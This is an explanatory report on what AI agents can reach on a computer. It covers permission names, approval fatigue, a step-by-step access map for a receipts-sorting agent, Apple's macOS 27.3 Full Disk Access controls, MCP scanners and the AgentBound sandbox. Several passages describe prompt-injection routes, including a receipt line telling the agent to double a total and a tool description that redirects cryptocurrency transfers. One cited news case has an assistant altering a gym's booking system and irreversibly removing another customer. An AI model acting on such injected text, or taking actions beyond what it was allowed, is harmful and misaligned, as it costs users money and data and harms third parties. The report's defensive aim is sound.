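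Android later began asking for sensitive permissions when an app first needs them, so these percentages don't describe current phones. They also come from people installing ordinary apps, which behave more predictably than agents.

For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people phones that recorded each time an app used a protected resource, such as the user's location, and then interviewed them about examples. At least 80% would have blocked one or more of the requests, and overall the participants wanted to block more than a third. Each app already had permission for what it did, but participants objected to particular uses, often because they hadn't expected the app to need that data at that moment.

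The employee with the Signal reminder reacted similarly. She may have accepted notification access in general, but she was shocked when Muse used it on a message from her sister.

### Habits from the iPhone

Gruber argues that many Mac users agree to every permission request, a habit they carry over from their iPhones, where doing so is fairly safe. He says they assume Apple wouldn't let them allow anything truly dangerous. He puts the number of Mac users at about 150 million and thinks most have little technical knowledge.

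The difference between the devices is real, and the Signal tests support it, since Muse got the messages on a Mac but not on an iPhone. Gruber offers much less evidence about what users believe. His article cites no survey, and he asks readers who work in Apple stores whether complaints about agents are increasing.

Habits from the iPhone also can't explain the surprise on Android, where notification access did let Muse read Signal. Lack of technical knowledge wasn't an obvious cause there either, since the people who complained worked at Meta. Gruber's argument is most convincing for someone who moves between an iPhone and a Mac and has never needed to know how they differ. A study could test it by asking iPhone owners and Android owners what the same Mac permission allows. If he is right, the iPhone owners should underestimate it more.

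### Names that describe a mechanism

Many permissions have names that describe how an app gets access, and users have to infer what it could do with that access:

| Permission | What the name suggests | What it can allow an agent to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Help for people with disabilities | Read and operate other apps |
| Screen Recording | Making videos of the screen | Read a private chat that is open |
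| Notification access | Seeing that something has arrived | Read the text of an incoming message |
| Full Disk Access | Opening files on the drive | Search years of mail and texts |

None of these names refers to messages, although each permission can expose them. Someone who thinks of messages as stored in an app and files as stored in a folder has no reason to expect Full Disk Access to expose old conversations.

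A permission's name can also overstate what it grants. In August 2018, when Apple was testing Full Disk Access in macOS Mojave, *Swift 4.2*, an index of articles from The Eclectic Light Company, included the summary "Giving an app Full Disk Access doesn't." Some protected data needed a separate approval. The permission opens less than the word "full" implies, though more than many people expect.

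The 2012 comprehension scores fit this explanation, because those participants saw the permission names and still couldn't say what the permissions allowed. But the scores don't prove that better names would fix the problem. A name has room for only a few words, and "Can read your messages" would leave out browsing history and backups. A better name also wouldn't help the large majority who didn't look at the screen.

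### One approval, many effects

Even a clear permission name can't help much when one approval covers many effects. Someone might give Muse notification access so it can mention a delayed parcel. The same approval can expose a bank alert, a clinic's reminder and a message from a sister. The user is probably thinking of the parcel, because it's the reason for the request.

Macs have the same problem, and a permission can be much broader than the reason for requesting it. ChatGPT's Messages plugin, for instance, requests access to almost the whole disk to search one database, so a user who fully understands the plugin could still misjudge how much access they have granted.

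This explanation fits the Signal cases better than the iPhone explanation does, because it applies to both Android and the Mac. It doesn't fit all of Aten's account, because Muse had a separate setting for Messages, which Aten says he declined. If that is accurate, the problem was that he refused a narrow permission in Muse while a broad one was in place in macOS, and a user could easily assume that the refusal alone kept Muse out of Messages.

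Splitting each approval into smaller ones would make the effects clearer, but users would then have to answer more prompts.

### Repeated prompts and routine approval

Meta executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action can start approving requests by reflex. Muse therefore asks before taking more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized.

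Published figures show that people approve most of what agents request. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. That number is often the first evidence offered for approval fatigue, but it can't show by itself that people are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful:

| User | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
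|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 of 10 | 60 of 990 | 93% |
| Careless | 0 of 10 | 70 of 990 | 93% |

Both users approve 930 requests. Telling them apart would require a test that plants harmful requests and counts how many each user approves.

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that fatigue doesn't fully explain the change. Some of them seem to have stopped checking each step in advance and started watching the work instead. That can be a sensible way to supervise code changes, which are usually easy to reverse, but it offers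 less protection against actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email.

People can also make bad decisions about requests they have read carefully. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) studied how well people oversee the privacy of language-model agents. They had 300 people write replies to messages and then compare them with an agent's replies. Harmful disclosures rose from 15.7% with the participants' own replies to 55.0% once they could choose the agent's. Many preferred the agent's version, or thought both were good, even though it revealed more. The participants had the full text in front of them, so reflexive clicking can't be the whole explanation.

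These three studies show how people respond to a request, but none measured what people believe an agent can reach. Someone may approve a harmful action while fully understanding the permission behind it.

Repeated prompts can also lead people to grant much broader access. In *Adobe InDesign 2026” wants to access data from other apps*, Attinger (2026) asked on Adobe's support forum how to stop that macOS message from reappearing in the page-layout program. The answer marked as correct was to turn on Full Disk Access for InDesign. *Open message* (2023), a forum thread about the music program MuseScore, includes the same advice as a temporary fix. The person who gave it had investigated the prompt and found it harmless because MuseScore was only reading its own sound files.

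In both cases, the user could stop a prompt about narrow access by granting one of the broadest permissions on a Mac. The advice works, and the apps may be trustworthy. But the user may well remember the change only as a way to stop an annoying message, without realizing that the app can now read their mail.

On a MacRumors forum, a user called Larsenv described granting Full Disk Access to two utilities to try to stop repeated prompts about the window picker, which controls what an app can capture on the screen. Full Disk Access governs stored files, so granting it gave the utilities access to private files without stopping the prompts.

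Three forum threads show how someone can end up granting broad access without ever weighing it as a privacy decision. They can't show how common this is, especially since people whose prompts work normally have no reason to post.

Users can forget such a grant while it is still in effect. Someone who gave a terminal program Full Disk Access years ago to stop a prompt may now run a coding agent in that terminal. North Pole Security's *Protect iMessage Database from Unauthorized Access* points out that programs run with this access can read the user's iMessage history.

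### Users who understand the access and accept it

Some people know exactly what they are granting. Heer grants Full Disk Access to several programs to avoid permission requests while moving around the Mac's drives. Gruber uses several apps that couldn't work properly without it and would be severely hampered by having to authorize each action. Both worry that Apple will restrict the permission too much. An extra warning slows them down without telling them anything new.

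Other users understand the request for Full Disk Access and refuse it. When MacRumors (2026) reported on ChatGPT's Messages plugin, one reader quoted the sentence about Full Disk Access and replied, "That's a hard no." The comment received 27 votes. People who comment on a Mac news site are a poor sample of Mac users, but they show that the permission's name is enough to make some people refuse.

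Usefulness is a real reason to accept risk. In *Meta's Amusing Muse*, Siegler (2026), who had mocked Meta's AI products for months, calls Muse "pretty great" and the first Meta product in a long time that the columnist really likes using. Muse had more than 10 million downloads by November, and Meta says about a quarter of the people who set up an account return each day.

Those figures show that people find Muse worth using, but they don't measure whether people know what it can read. Someone can value the reminders without knowing that they draw on Signal. To find out how many users have made an informed choice, a researcher would have to ask them what Muse can access, show them the correct answer, and see how many then change their settings.

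## How can you map the surface before granting access?

A map of an agent's action surface is a written list of what the agent can reach in one setup. A careful user can make one in a spreadsheet before granting any access, when refusing it still has no downside. A small organization can do the same, as long as one person keeps the list up to date.

### Ten steps

1. State the task in one sentence. "Help with my finances" doesn't rule anything out, but "sort this month's receipts and draft an expense report" rules out most of a laptop.
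2. List every tool, folder, app, site, account and plugin the agent would have. Include the agent's built-in tools, which may not appear on any list of plugins.
3. For each item, list the possible operations: read, write, delete, send, pay, run, and change permissions. Anthropic sorts Claude's tools into just two groups, read and write, but its write group includes both creating a calendar invitation and running a command.
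4. Name the account each operation would use. A shared company account may give the agent access to colleagues' data as well as the user's.
5. Follow indirect reach. Look for stored keys, linked accounts, scripts that other programs run, and mailboxes that receive password-reset links. Add whatever these open to the list, and repeat until nothing new turns up.
6. Mark every source of text that a stranger could have written, and every exit channel. A mailbox usually gets both marks.
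7. Mark what nobody can undo, such as a payment, a sent message, or a change to a file that has no backup.
8. Note how long each grant lasts and who can widen it. That could be the user, an administrator, a developer who releases an update, or the agent itself if it can edit its own settings.
9. Remove what the task doesn't need. If the need is doubtful, leave the item out and see whether the task fails, because adding access later is easy.
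10. Test the setup with dummy data, and repeat the process after updates.

With the marks from step 6, the user only has to check each tool, not every pair of tools. Twenty tools make 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, too many to check by hand. If none of the 20 tools is an exit channel, no combination of them can send data out.

Step 8 finds permissions that are no longer needed. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, describes a server that starts with read-only access to a company's code. The company then grants the server write access for a new feature. The developer later drops the feature, but the write access remains, and anyone who steals the credential can use it.

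### A checklist of nine surfaces

It is easy to leave things out in step 2, because a setup screen may name only the connections the maker is offering. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen and colleagues list nine "capability surfaces", the kinds of resource an agent may affect through its tools:

- Files and folders
- The shell and other running programs
- The network
- The browser, with its logins and cookies
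- Credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens
- Cloud services
- Code repositories, and the systems that build and publish software from them
- Memory stores, where an agent keeps information between sessions
- Physical devices

For each surface on the list, the user asks whether the agent could reach it, even indirectly. One action can affect several surfaces. If a company's website updates whenever someone changes its code, an agent that edits a file in the repository also changes the public site.

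Chen and colleagues made the list to classify research papers and didn't test it as a checklist for users. It has no separate entry for email, which matters more to most people than code repositories do, so it makes sense to add email as a tenth entry.

### Where to look up existing grants

No single screen shows everything an agent can reach. The facts are spread over at least five places, and each leaves something out:

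| Place | Where to look | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | System Settings, under Privacy & Security | Files the user has opened in the app through a file dialog |
| Windows | Settings, under Privacy & security; the Security tab in a folder's Properties; Credential Manager for saved logins; Task Scheduler for automatic jobs | Ordinary desktop programs, which can open the user's files without a separate grant |
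| Browser | Each extension's details page; the list of sites that have stored data | Whether the user is still signed in to a listed site |
| Online account | The security settings, usually on a page for connected or third-party apps | API tokens and app passwords, which often have pages of their own |
| The agent's own settings | Connectors, plugins, saved approvals and scheduled tasks | Permissions that the operating system or an account provider controls |

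On a Mac, the most important headings are Full Disk Access, Files & Folders, Accessibility, Screen Recording and Automation, though some names vary between versions. *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* (Bonnett, 2026) reports that Apple strongly advises against granting Full Disk Access to AI agents, so an agent under that heading is the first thing to question. An agent that runs from a command line shares Terminal's permissions, so the user should look for Terminal as well.

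*Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access*, a blog post, points out that the Mac's Privacy & Security settings don't list the access an app gets when the user picks a file in an Open dialog. According to the post, this access lasts until the user resets the Mac's privacy decisions with a Terminal command and restarts.

Checking the settings is more reliable than remembering which prompts appeared. Before macOS 27, an app that tried to read the private data folder of another developer's app triggered a prompt. According to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, macOS 27 refuses without showing a prompt, and the user can allow the access only by finding the entry in Privacy & Security.

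In a company, the agent's own settings can take the longest to check. *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* (2026), a guide from the security company PromptArmor, goes through Cowork's settings one by one. Some depend on others in ways their names don't suggest. For example, plugins need skills to be on, and skills need a code-execution setting whose label mentions only chat.

### The receipts case: the access on offer

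Suppose the owner of a small design studio keeps receipts in a folder on a Mac and wants an agent to sort them each month and draft an expense report. The owner will check the report and send it to an accountant. During setup, the agent offers to connect to the whole home folder, the studio's email and the owner's Chrome browser, which is signed in to many sites. The agent has tools for reading, writing, moving and deleting files, but no shell.

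The table below shows the result of steps 2 to 8. In the "Marks" column, "In" means that a stranger may have written some of the content, "Out" means an exit channel, and "Final" means that some of the effects can't be undone.

| Surface | What the agent could reach | Operations | Account used | Marks | Access lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Receipts, tax returns, client contracts, photos | Read, write, delete | The owner's Mac login | In, Final | The owner disconnects the folder |
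| Email | The whole studio mailbox | Read, send, delete | The studio's mail account | In, Out, Final | The owner revokes the connector's access |
| Browser | Every signed-in site, including the bank | Read, write, delete, send, pay, change permissions | The owner's account on each site | In, Out, Final | The owner removes the browser extension |
| Shell | Commands added to the `.zshrc` file | Run | The owner's Mac login | Out, Final | The owner finds and deletes the commands |
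| Network | Any server that a web page or an added command contacts | Read, send | The owner's Mac login | In, Out, Final | The browser and shell routes close |
| Credentials | An SSH key, a cloud token, password-reset emails | Read, change passwords | The owner's accounts | Final | The owner replaces each key and password |
| Cloud services | The studio's web hosting and shared files | Read, write, delete, change permissions | The studio's hosting account | In, Out, Final | The owner revokes the token |
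| Code repositories | The code of the studio's website | Read, write, run | The account the SSH key opens | Out, Final | The owner revokes the SSH key |
| Memory | The agent's notes from earlier tasks | Read, write | The owner's account with the agent's maker | In | The owner erases the notes |
| Physical devices | The office door lock, through its website | Unlock | The owner's account for the lock | Final | The owner signs out of that site |

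The setup screen listed only the first three rows. The others come from step 5 and the checklist. The shell has a row because the agent can add commands to `.zshrc` for the Mac's own shell to run later. Those commands could use the SSH key to change the studio's website. The lock has a row because the owner is signed in to its website, along with many others, and few people setting up an expense agent would think of it.

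Most of these actions would be strange for an agent working with a folder of receipts. The map shows what could happen after a mistake or a prompt injection rather than what is likely, so the marks help decide which rows deserve attention first. A row marked "Final" is more urgent than one whose effects a backup can reverse.

Step 8 also shows that removing the browser extension ends the agent's access to the sites but doesn't undo anything the agent has changed there. For example, if the agent has approved another app's access to the owner's cloud storage, that app keeps its access until the owner revokes it separately.

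### The receipts case: the reduced version

In step 9, the owner compares each row with the task. To sort receipts, the agent must read them and write files, and it needs a place to save the report. It doesn't need to send anything, make payments or visit websites.

The owner therefore creates a folder called Expenses, copies the month's receipts into it, and connects only that folder. The originals stay where they were. The owner also declines the email and browser connections, and turns off the agent's memory for this task if the product allows it. The map now has two rows:

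| Resource | Operations | Account used | Marks | Access lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of this month's receipts | Read, write, delete | The owner's Mac login | In | The owner disconnects the folder after the task |
| Sorted copies and the draft report | Read, write, delete | The owner's Mac login | None | The same time |

Many agents can't be given read-only access to a folder, so an agent connected to a folder of receipts could delete one. If the agent works on copies, the owner can replace a deleted file in a few seconds.

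The two versions compare as follows:

| | Access offered | Reduced access |
|---|---|---|
| Rows on the map | 10 | 2 |
| Private data within reach | The home folder, the mailbox and every signed-in site | One month's receipts |
| Untrusted inputs | Downloaded files, emails and web pages | Receipts |
| Exit channels | Email, websites and added commands | None |
| An example of lasting harm | A payment to a stranger | A false expense claim, if the owner sends the draft unchecked |
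| Extra work for the owner | None | Copying the receipts, saving those that arrive by email, and sending the report |

By the earlier route count, the three connections on offer allow up to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 direct routes to a leak, and the reduced version allows none. With the reduced version, the owner has to save emailed receipts, which takes only five minutes a month if 15 arrive and each takes 20 seconds.

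An owner who gets hundreds of emailed receipts may not want to save them by hand. A mail rule could instead forward them to a separate mailbox, with read-only access for the agent. This adds an untrusted input and a small private store, but still no exit channel. The agent also can't reach the password-reset links in the main mailbox.

Some risk remains in the reduced version. A receipt could contain hidden text that tells the agent to record $900 instead of $90. If the draft is a spreadsheet, it could also leak data after the agent has finished, through a formula that contacts a web address when somebody opens the file. The owner can avoid both problems by asking for a plain text report and checking the amounts before sending it.

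The row for exit channels also needs checking against the product. According to Anthropic, the setting that limits network access in Cowork doesn't apply to web search, fetching web pages or MCP servers. Fetching is limited to search results and addresses the user has shared, but a search query is itself text that leaves the session. An owner who uses Cowork for this task should therefore list web search as a narrow exit channel. On Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator can turn web search off.

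### Testing with dummy data

A setting may not work as labeled. When PromptArmor tested the list of blocked sites for Claude in Chrome, the list "did not appear to restrict access". A company that relied on the list without trying to open a blocked site could have missed this. PromptArmor's guide dates from June 2026, and Anthropic may have changed the feature since.

For the receipts agent, the owner could run this test before using real files:

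1. Put ten made-up receipts with a known total in the Expenses folder.
2. Put a file called `canary.txt`, containing an invented word, in the home folder outside Expenses.
3. Ask the agent to open `canary.txt`, and check its log to see what happened.
4. Add a line to one receipt that tells AI assistants to double the total, then run the task.
5. Compare the report with the known total, and look for files that have changed unexpectedly.

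The third step tests the limit on files. The limit worked if the log shows that the agent tried to open the file and the harness or operating system blocked it. If the model declined to try, the test doesn't show whether a limit exists, because the model might try next time.

The fourth step tests the model's resistance to prompt injection, so the owner can learn little from one run. Even 20 clean runs out of 20 would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level, and a different injected line might still succeed. The reduced version therefore shouldn't depend on the model passing the test.

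An agent with email needs a test mailbox of made-up messages, and one with a browser needs a new browser profile with no real logins. Testing in the owner's real accounts could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

The owner should repeat steps 2 to 10 after updating the agent, its plugins or the operating system, and after adding any connection. Repeating them after every change the maker announces is unrealistic. PromptArmor counted more than 100 changes to Claude between January and June 2026, many of which wouldn't affect a receipts folder. It's easier to keep up a check on a fixed date each month, plus one whenever the maker announces a new default.

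### What published methods cover

Several organizations have published lists and tools that help with parts of this work, but none replaces the map, because each was made for a different purpose.

OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, released a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, names all ten, including Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, Identity and Privilege Abuse, and Rogue Agents. The list also covers problems that can arise without an attack. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, tool misuse can result from an ambiguous request or excessive privileges.

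OWASP also proposes "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This adds a limit on autonomy to the limit on access that least privilege already sets. For example, two agents may have the same access to a folder, but one works through it unattended every night while the other waits for its user to start each task.

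The OWASP list is most useful after step 8, as a set of questions to ask about a finished map, because a general list of risks doesn't include details of the studio's setup, such as the SSH key in the home folder.

Government guidance comes closer to the ten steps. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organizations to limit an agent's rights to the exact resources, operations and time the work requires. It also advises them to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to prevent agents from changing their own privileges.

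One of its invented examples shows why checking permissions once isn't enough. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments.

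The guidance is written for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and much of its advice assumes a security team. It explains what good permissions look like but doesn't show how to inventory what one agent can reach on one computer. Anyone can follow its broadest recommendation, to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but doing so would rule out many of the uses that makers advertise.

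Scanning tools can do part of step 2 automatically. Snyk's *Agent Scan* searches a computer for known agents' settings files and finds their MCP servers and skills. Its `inspect` command prints the description of each tool a server offers, which helps with step 3. Permission manifests, in which a server would declare the access it needs, could make this easier.

Scanning has its own risks. To get a local server's tool list, Agent Scan has to start the server by running whatever command the settings file contains. It shows the command and asks for consent first, and Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar settings inside a sandbox. The scan also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk.

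A scanner that looks for MCP servers can also miss an agent's most powerful tools. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) excluded 2,068 sessions from its test of a Cisco scanner because the agents in them used built-in tools, so there was no server to scan. If the receipts agent's file tools are also built in, a scan for MCP servers could report no problems even though the agent has access to the whole home folder.

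Scanners raise false alarms too. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that one of Cisco's scanning methods labeled harmless servers unsafe because it judged tools by their descriptions instead of their code. Another scanner treated ordinary file access as a sign of compromise. These are errors when checking a server for flaws, but a warning that a tool is powerful is still useful for mapping, because a deletion tool belongs on the map even if its code has no flaws.

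Most scanners examine tools one at a time. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, built a scanner that also looks for dangerous sequences of tools. They ran it on 10,121 MCP servers. They checked its reports for a sample of 100 servers by hand and confirmed 19 of the 20 dangerous sequences reported there, spread over nine servers. When they ran the last tool in each of the 19 sequences by itself, it never produced the harmful effect. Three existing scanners reported no sequences.

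In one of the confirmed sequences, the agent used a server that controls a browser to open an attacker's page, click its file-selection button, and upload a private file from the computer. A user who marks the browser as both an untrusted input and an exit channel in step 6 would find this route without a scanner.

Zha and colleagues looked for sequences only within individual servers, so they would miss one that reads a file with one server and emails it with another. They also collected the servers between April and July 2025, and many have probably changed since.

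| Method | What it covers | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's top ten | Kinds of risk, including misuse of legitimate tools | Finding out what a particular agent can reach |
| Australian Signals Directorate's guidance | Limits on resources, operations and time; reversibility; repeated reviews | Making the inventory |
| Nine capability surfaces | Kinds of resource | Operations, accounts, the length of each grant, and email as a separate entry |
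| Snyk's Agent Scan | Installed agents, MCP servers and skills | Signed-in sites, connected folders and stored keys |
| Zha and colleagues' scanner | Dangerous sequences of tools within one server | Sequences that use several servers or built-in tools |
| The ten steps | One agent, one task and the accounts involved | Flaws and hidden behavior in the software |

The methods work best together. A small organization could build its first list with a scanner, use the nine surfaces to find what the scanner missed, and then check the result against OWASP's risks. A single user with one folder to sort can skip the scanner.

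### Why a map is always incomplete

The person making the map can't get some of the information they need. The user can read an MCP server's tool descriptions, but the code behind a remote server is on somebody else's computer. A nightly job that runs a shared script may appear only in an administrator's settings. Few people could list everything in their own home folder, and one forgotten settings file with a token in it can give an agent access to a whole cloud account.

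Leaving out a connection is a worse mistake than including an unnecessary row. If the studio's owner overlooks the SSH key, the map will seem to show that the agent can't change the website.

The facts on a map also change after the user writes them down. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet, reports a churn rate of 41.6% over three days and warns that its findings about a particular server may no longer hold. The figure doesn't cover servers that run on users' own computers, which may be the majority, but it is still a good reason to date every map.

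Some harm comes from combining pieces of information that each look harmless on their own. *MCP-38* gives the example of an agent that combines a person's name, location and schedule from separate sources. None of the three needs to be secret, but together they can show a stranger when the person's house will be empty.

An agent may also do something that a service's rules are supposed to prevent. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. The user had asked only for a booking. A map based on the gym's rules would have listed only booking and cancelling the user's own classes, so it would have omitted both actions.

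If the owner doesn't know whether the agent can do something, they should mark it "unknown" on the map and treat it as possible. For example, if the owner doesn't know whether the bank asks for a code before every payment, the map should show that the agent can pay. This makes a map of the whole home folder, the mailbox and the browser long and full of guesses, whereas the owner can look through every file in the Expenses folder in a few minutes.

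## How well do permissions and sandboxes limit the surface?

Permissions and sandboxes are good at keeping an agent away from things its user never gave it access to. They are much less effective at preventing misuse of the access it has, because a harmful action in an approved folder or account can look the same as a useful one. Each limit also has a drawback, usually extra setup or tasks the agent can no longer do.

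### Apple's new steps for Full Disk Access

On October 2, 2026, Apple announced that users would be able to grant Full Disk Access only "with very explicit user action", as Voorhees (2026) reported in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*. Apple's reason was that the permission becomes riskier as AI agents grow more capable and autonomous. The new controls appeared on November 16 in the second beta of macOS 27.3. Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* and a Mac developer's account, Tsai (2026), *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describe these steps:

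1. The user opens the Full Disk Access list in System Settings, clicks the plus button and finds the app on the disk. Earlier versions of macOS usually put an app on the list once it had tried to open a protected folder, so the user only had to flip a switch.
2. macOS shows a dialog in which the default button lets the user choose folders. The app then gets only the protected folders the user selects.
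3. A user who wants to give the app everything clicks "Bypass System Protections" instead. macOS lists three things the app could do: read, change, delete and export all the user's data; view hidden and recently deleted photos; and browse websites as the user. The user has to click a separate red OK button for each.
4. The "Turn On Full Disk Access" button then becomes active. The user clicks it, enters a password and clicks "Modify Settings".

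These confirmations describe the permission's effects, while the name "Full Disk Access" describes its mechanism. The third is probably the most informative, because few people would guess that a permission for files could let an app act as them on a website. *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS* (Heer, 2026) notes that this third confirmation mentions bank and medical accounts.

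Backup programs can still ask for access to the whole disk through a simpler allow-or-refuse prompt, and their developers can apply to Apple for an entitlement that preserves this. Known backup apps keep the old behavior for now, even without the entitlement (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*).

The published descriptions of the dialogs come from the second beta of macOS 27.3, so details may still change. On December 7, 2026, Apple gave developers a release candidate, which becomes the final version if no more bugs turn up (MacRumors, *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers*, 2026). AppleInsider expected the final release later in December (*iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available*, 2026).

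The update doesn't narrow permissions users have already granted, so someone who gave Terminal Full Disk Access years ago won't see the new questions. To narrow that grant, the user has to remove the app from the list and add it again. Viticci (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* that the beta shows apps with Full Disk Access in the menu bar. This may remind some people of a grant they had forgotten.

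Choosing a folder in the dialog also doesn't confine an agent to that folder, because the choice only affects access to protected folders. An ordinary Mac app can normally read the hidden folder that holds a developer's SSH keys without Full Disk Access, even after the user has picked a single folder for it.

### Limits on controlling other apps

The beta applies a similar design to System & App Protection Override, the new permission for automation tools. For each app the agent may control, the user can choose "Ask First" or "At Any Time". For example, an agent could use a calendar freely but have to ask before using the mail program.

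The user can also let the agent control everything. That takes five confirmations: the same three as for Full Disk Access, one for controlling the Mac and its settings, and one for monitoring everything the user does.

A blue indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that a Terminal command can hide it. Some early testers would welcome that, because the indicator also appears for window managers they have trusted for years. But an agent with shell access might also be able to run the command, so the indicator is more useful as a reminder than as a safeguard.

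Tsai found that full control doesn't seem to include Full Disk Access, although an app could get some of the same data by operating other apps. Apple tells users that an app with full control can access all their data. Both can be right, because Tsai is describing the app's permissions and Apple its authority, which in Miller's sense includes what it can do through other programs. Similarly, an agent limited to the mail program can still read every message there and send new ones.

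### Objections and favorable verdicts

Developers' main complaint is that an app can't ask macOS for particular folders. Tsai notes that it also can't find out which folders the user chose. An agent that sorts receipts therefore has to explain in its own window which folder to select, and the user has to find it in System Settings.

An agent can also go wrong when it doesn't know what it has access to. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* describes a related case, in which an app tries to read another developer's data and macOS's refusal looks like a missing file. An agent that mistakes a refusal for a missing file might tell its user that a document doesn't exist, or create a second one.

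Tsai would also like a read-only option, as a user who doesn't want an app to damage files and as a developer who doesn't want to request more access than the app needs. It would have prevented the deletion risk in the receipts example without any copying. This option would need a new kind of check, because The Eclectic Light Company found that macOS 26.4 checked for consent when an app read protected folders but not when it wrote to them.

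A third objection concerns competition. Viticci notes that Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, has comparable access but doesn't go through the same steps or appear in the Full Disk Access list. Heer adds that users of macOS 27 have to exclude an app if they don't want Siri to use it, whereas other companies' agents start without access. Heer doesn't think protecting Siri is Apple's motive, but expects the difference to favor it. A user who maps access by checking only the Full Disk Access list will also miss Siri, which can read much of the same data.

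Users may also start to ignore the warnings. Heer cites Unclack, a small utility that mutes the microphone while its user types. It has to monitor the keyboard, as spyware would, so it may need a similarly alarming dialog. People who repeatedly click through such dialogs for harmless utilities may do the same for an agent.

The developer Peter Steinberger, quoted by Tsai, complained that he could not let an agent build iPhone apps unattended on a Mac that holds no data worth protecting. Permission prompts are almost as disruptive on such a Mac as on one with sensitive data, but they protect much less.

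Several critics of Apple's October announcement liked the result. John Gruber, who had feared excessive restrictions, called it "a very considered design" and thinks it gives users more control. Heer thinks the folder option is an improvement overall. Viticci suggests that the new limits could even help Meta and OpenAI, because people who don't trust an agent with a whole disk might give it one folder. That depends on the companies making their agents work well with partial access.

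The folder option seems more valuable than the warnings. It helps people who would turn on Full Disk Access just to stop an annoying prompt, because the easiest button now grants narrower access. The warnings mainly help people who would refuse the permission if they understood it. A user who clicks through all of them gives the app the same access as before. The opinions so far come from writers and developers who know the Mac well, so they are weak evidence of how other users will react.

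### Declared permissions for MCP servers

Apple's dialogs apply to a whole app, including every MCP server that runs inside it. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, a paper presented in July, propose giving each server permissions of its own, as Android does for phone apps. The system has two parts. A manifest is a short file in which a server declares what kinds of access it needs, and a sandbox enforces the declaration. For a weather server it would work like this:

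1. The manifest declares one capability, outgoing network access. It doesn't mention files.
2. When the agent starts the server, the user approves a specific address, such as that of the weather service.
3. The sandbox starts the server in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the files and network. The server has no access except what the manifest declares and the user approves.
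4. If the agent requests file access for the server, the sandbox stops the launch, because the manifest doesn't include it.

Using a manifest doesn't require changing the server's code, and a language model can draft the manifest from that code. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests this way for 296 of the most popular MCP servers. According to those drafts, 83.1% of the servers need outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% write them.

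If 83.1% of servers need the network and 74.1% read files, at least 57.2% must do both. A manifest can't separate those two abilities in a server that needs both, so safety depends on the user approving only a narrow folder and a short list of addresses.

The draft manifests were fairly accurate, but the headline acceptance rate of 80.9% is based on only 21 decisions. The researchers sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers. Seventeen accepted the draft, four rejected it, four were still discussing it, and 71 never replied.

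The researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The model's manifests matched theirs on 96.5% of individual capabilities, but were identical for only 28 of the 48 servers. In most of the mismatches, the model had left out a capability. This is safer than adding an unnecessary one, because a missing permission makes a server fail rather than giving it access that could be misused.

### What the sandbox stopped

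To test the sandbox, Bühler and colleagues wrote a server that tries to steal the user's SSH key, and ran it under three sets of limits:

| Limits | Could it read the key? | Could it send the key out? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| No network access | Yes | No |
| No network access and no access to the key file | No | No |

They then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. By their account of each case, the sandbox blocked eight attacks and failed to block five. The last server combined several attacks, and the result depended on which one it used. One of the blocked servers posed as a Google Maps tool but secretly sent its requests to an address that wasn't on its allowed list.

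One of the attacks that got through came from a server that tells the time. Its tool description included an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to an attacker's address. The time server did nothing forbidden. The agent sent the money with a different tool, which was allowed to make transfers, and the sandbox doesn't check who receives them.

Bühler and colleagues say the sandbox stopped every attack that targeted system resources and went beyond its permissions. The sandbox is meant to do this, but the claim doesn't cover attacks that stay within those permissions. The postmark-mcp package, which secretly copied users' emails to an outside address, would probably have got past the sandbox. The package needed access to Postmark's servers, and the extra recipient could be included in the same permitted request.

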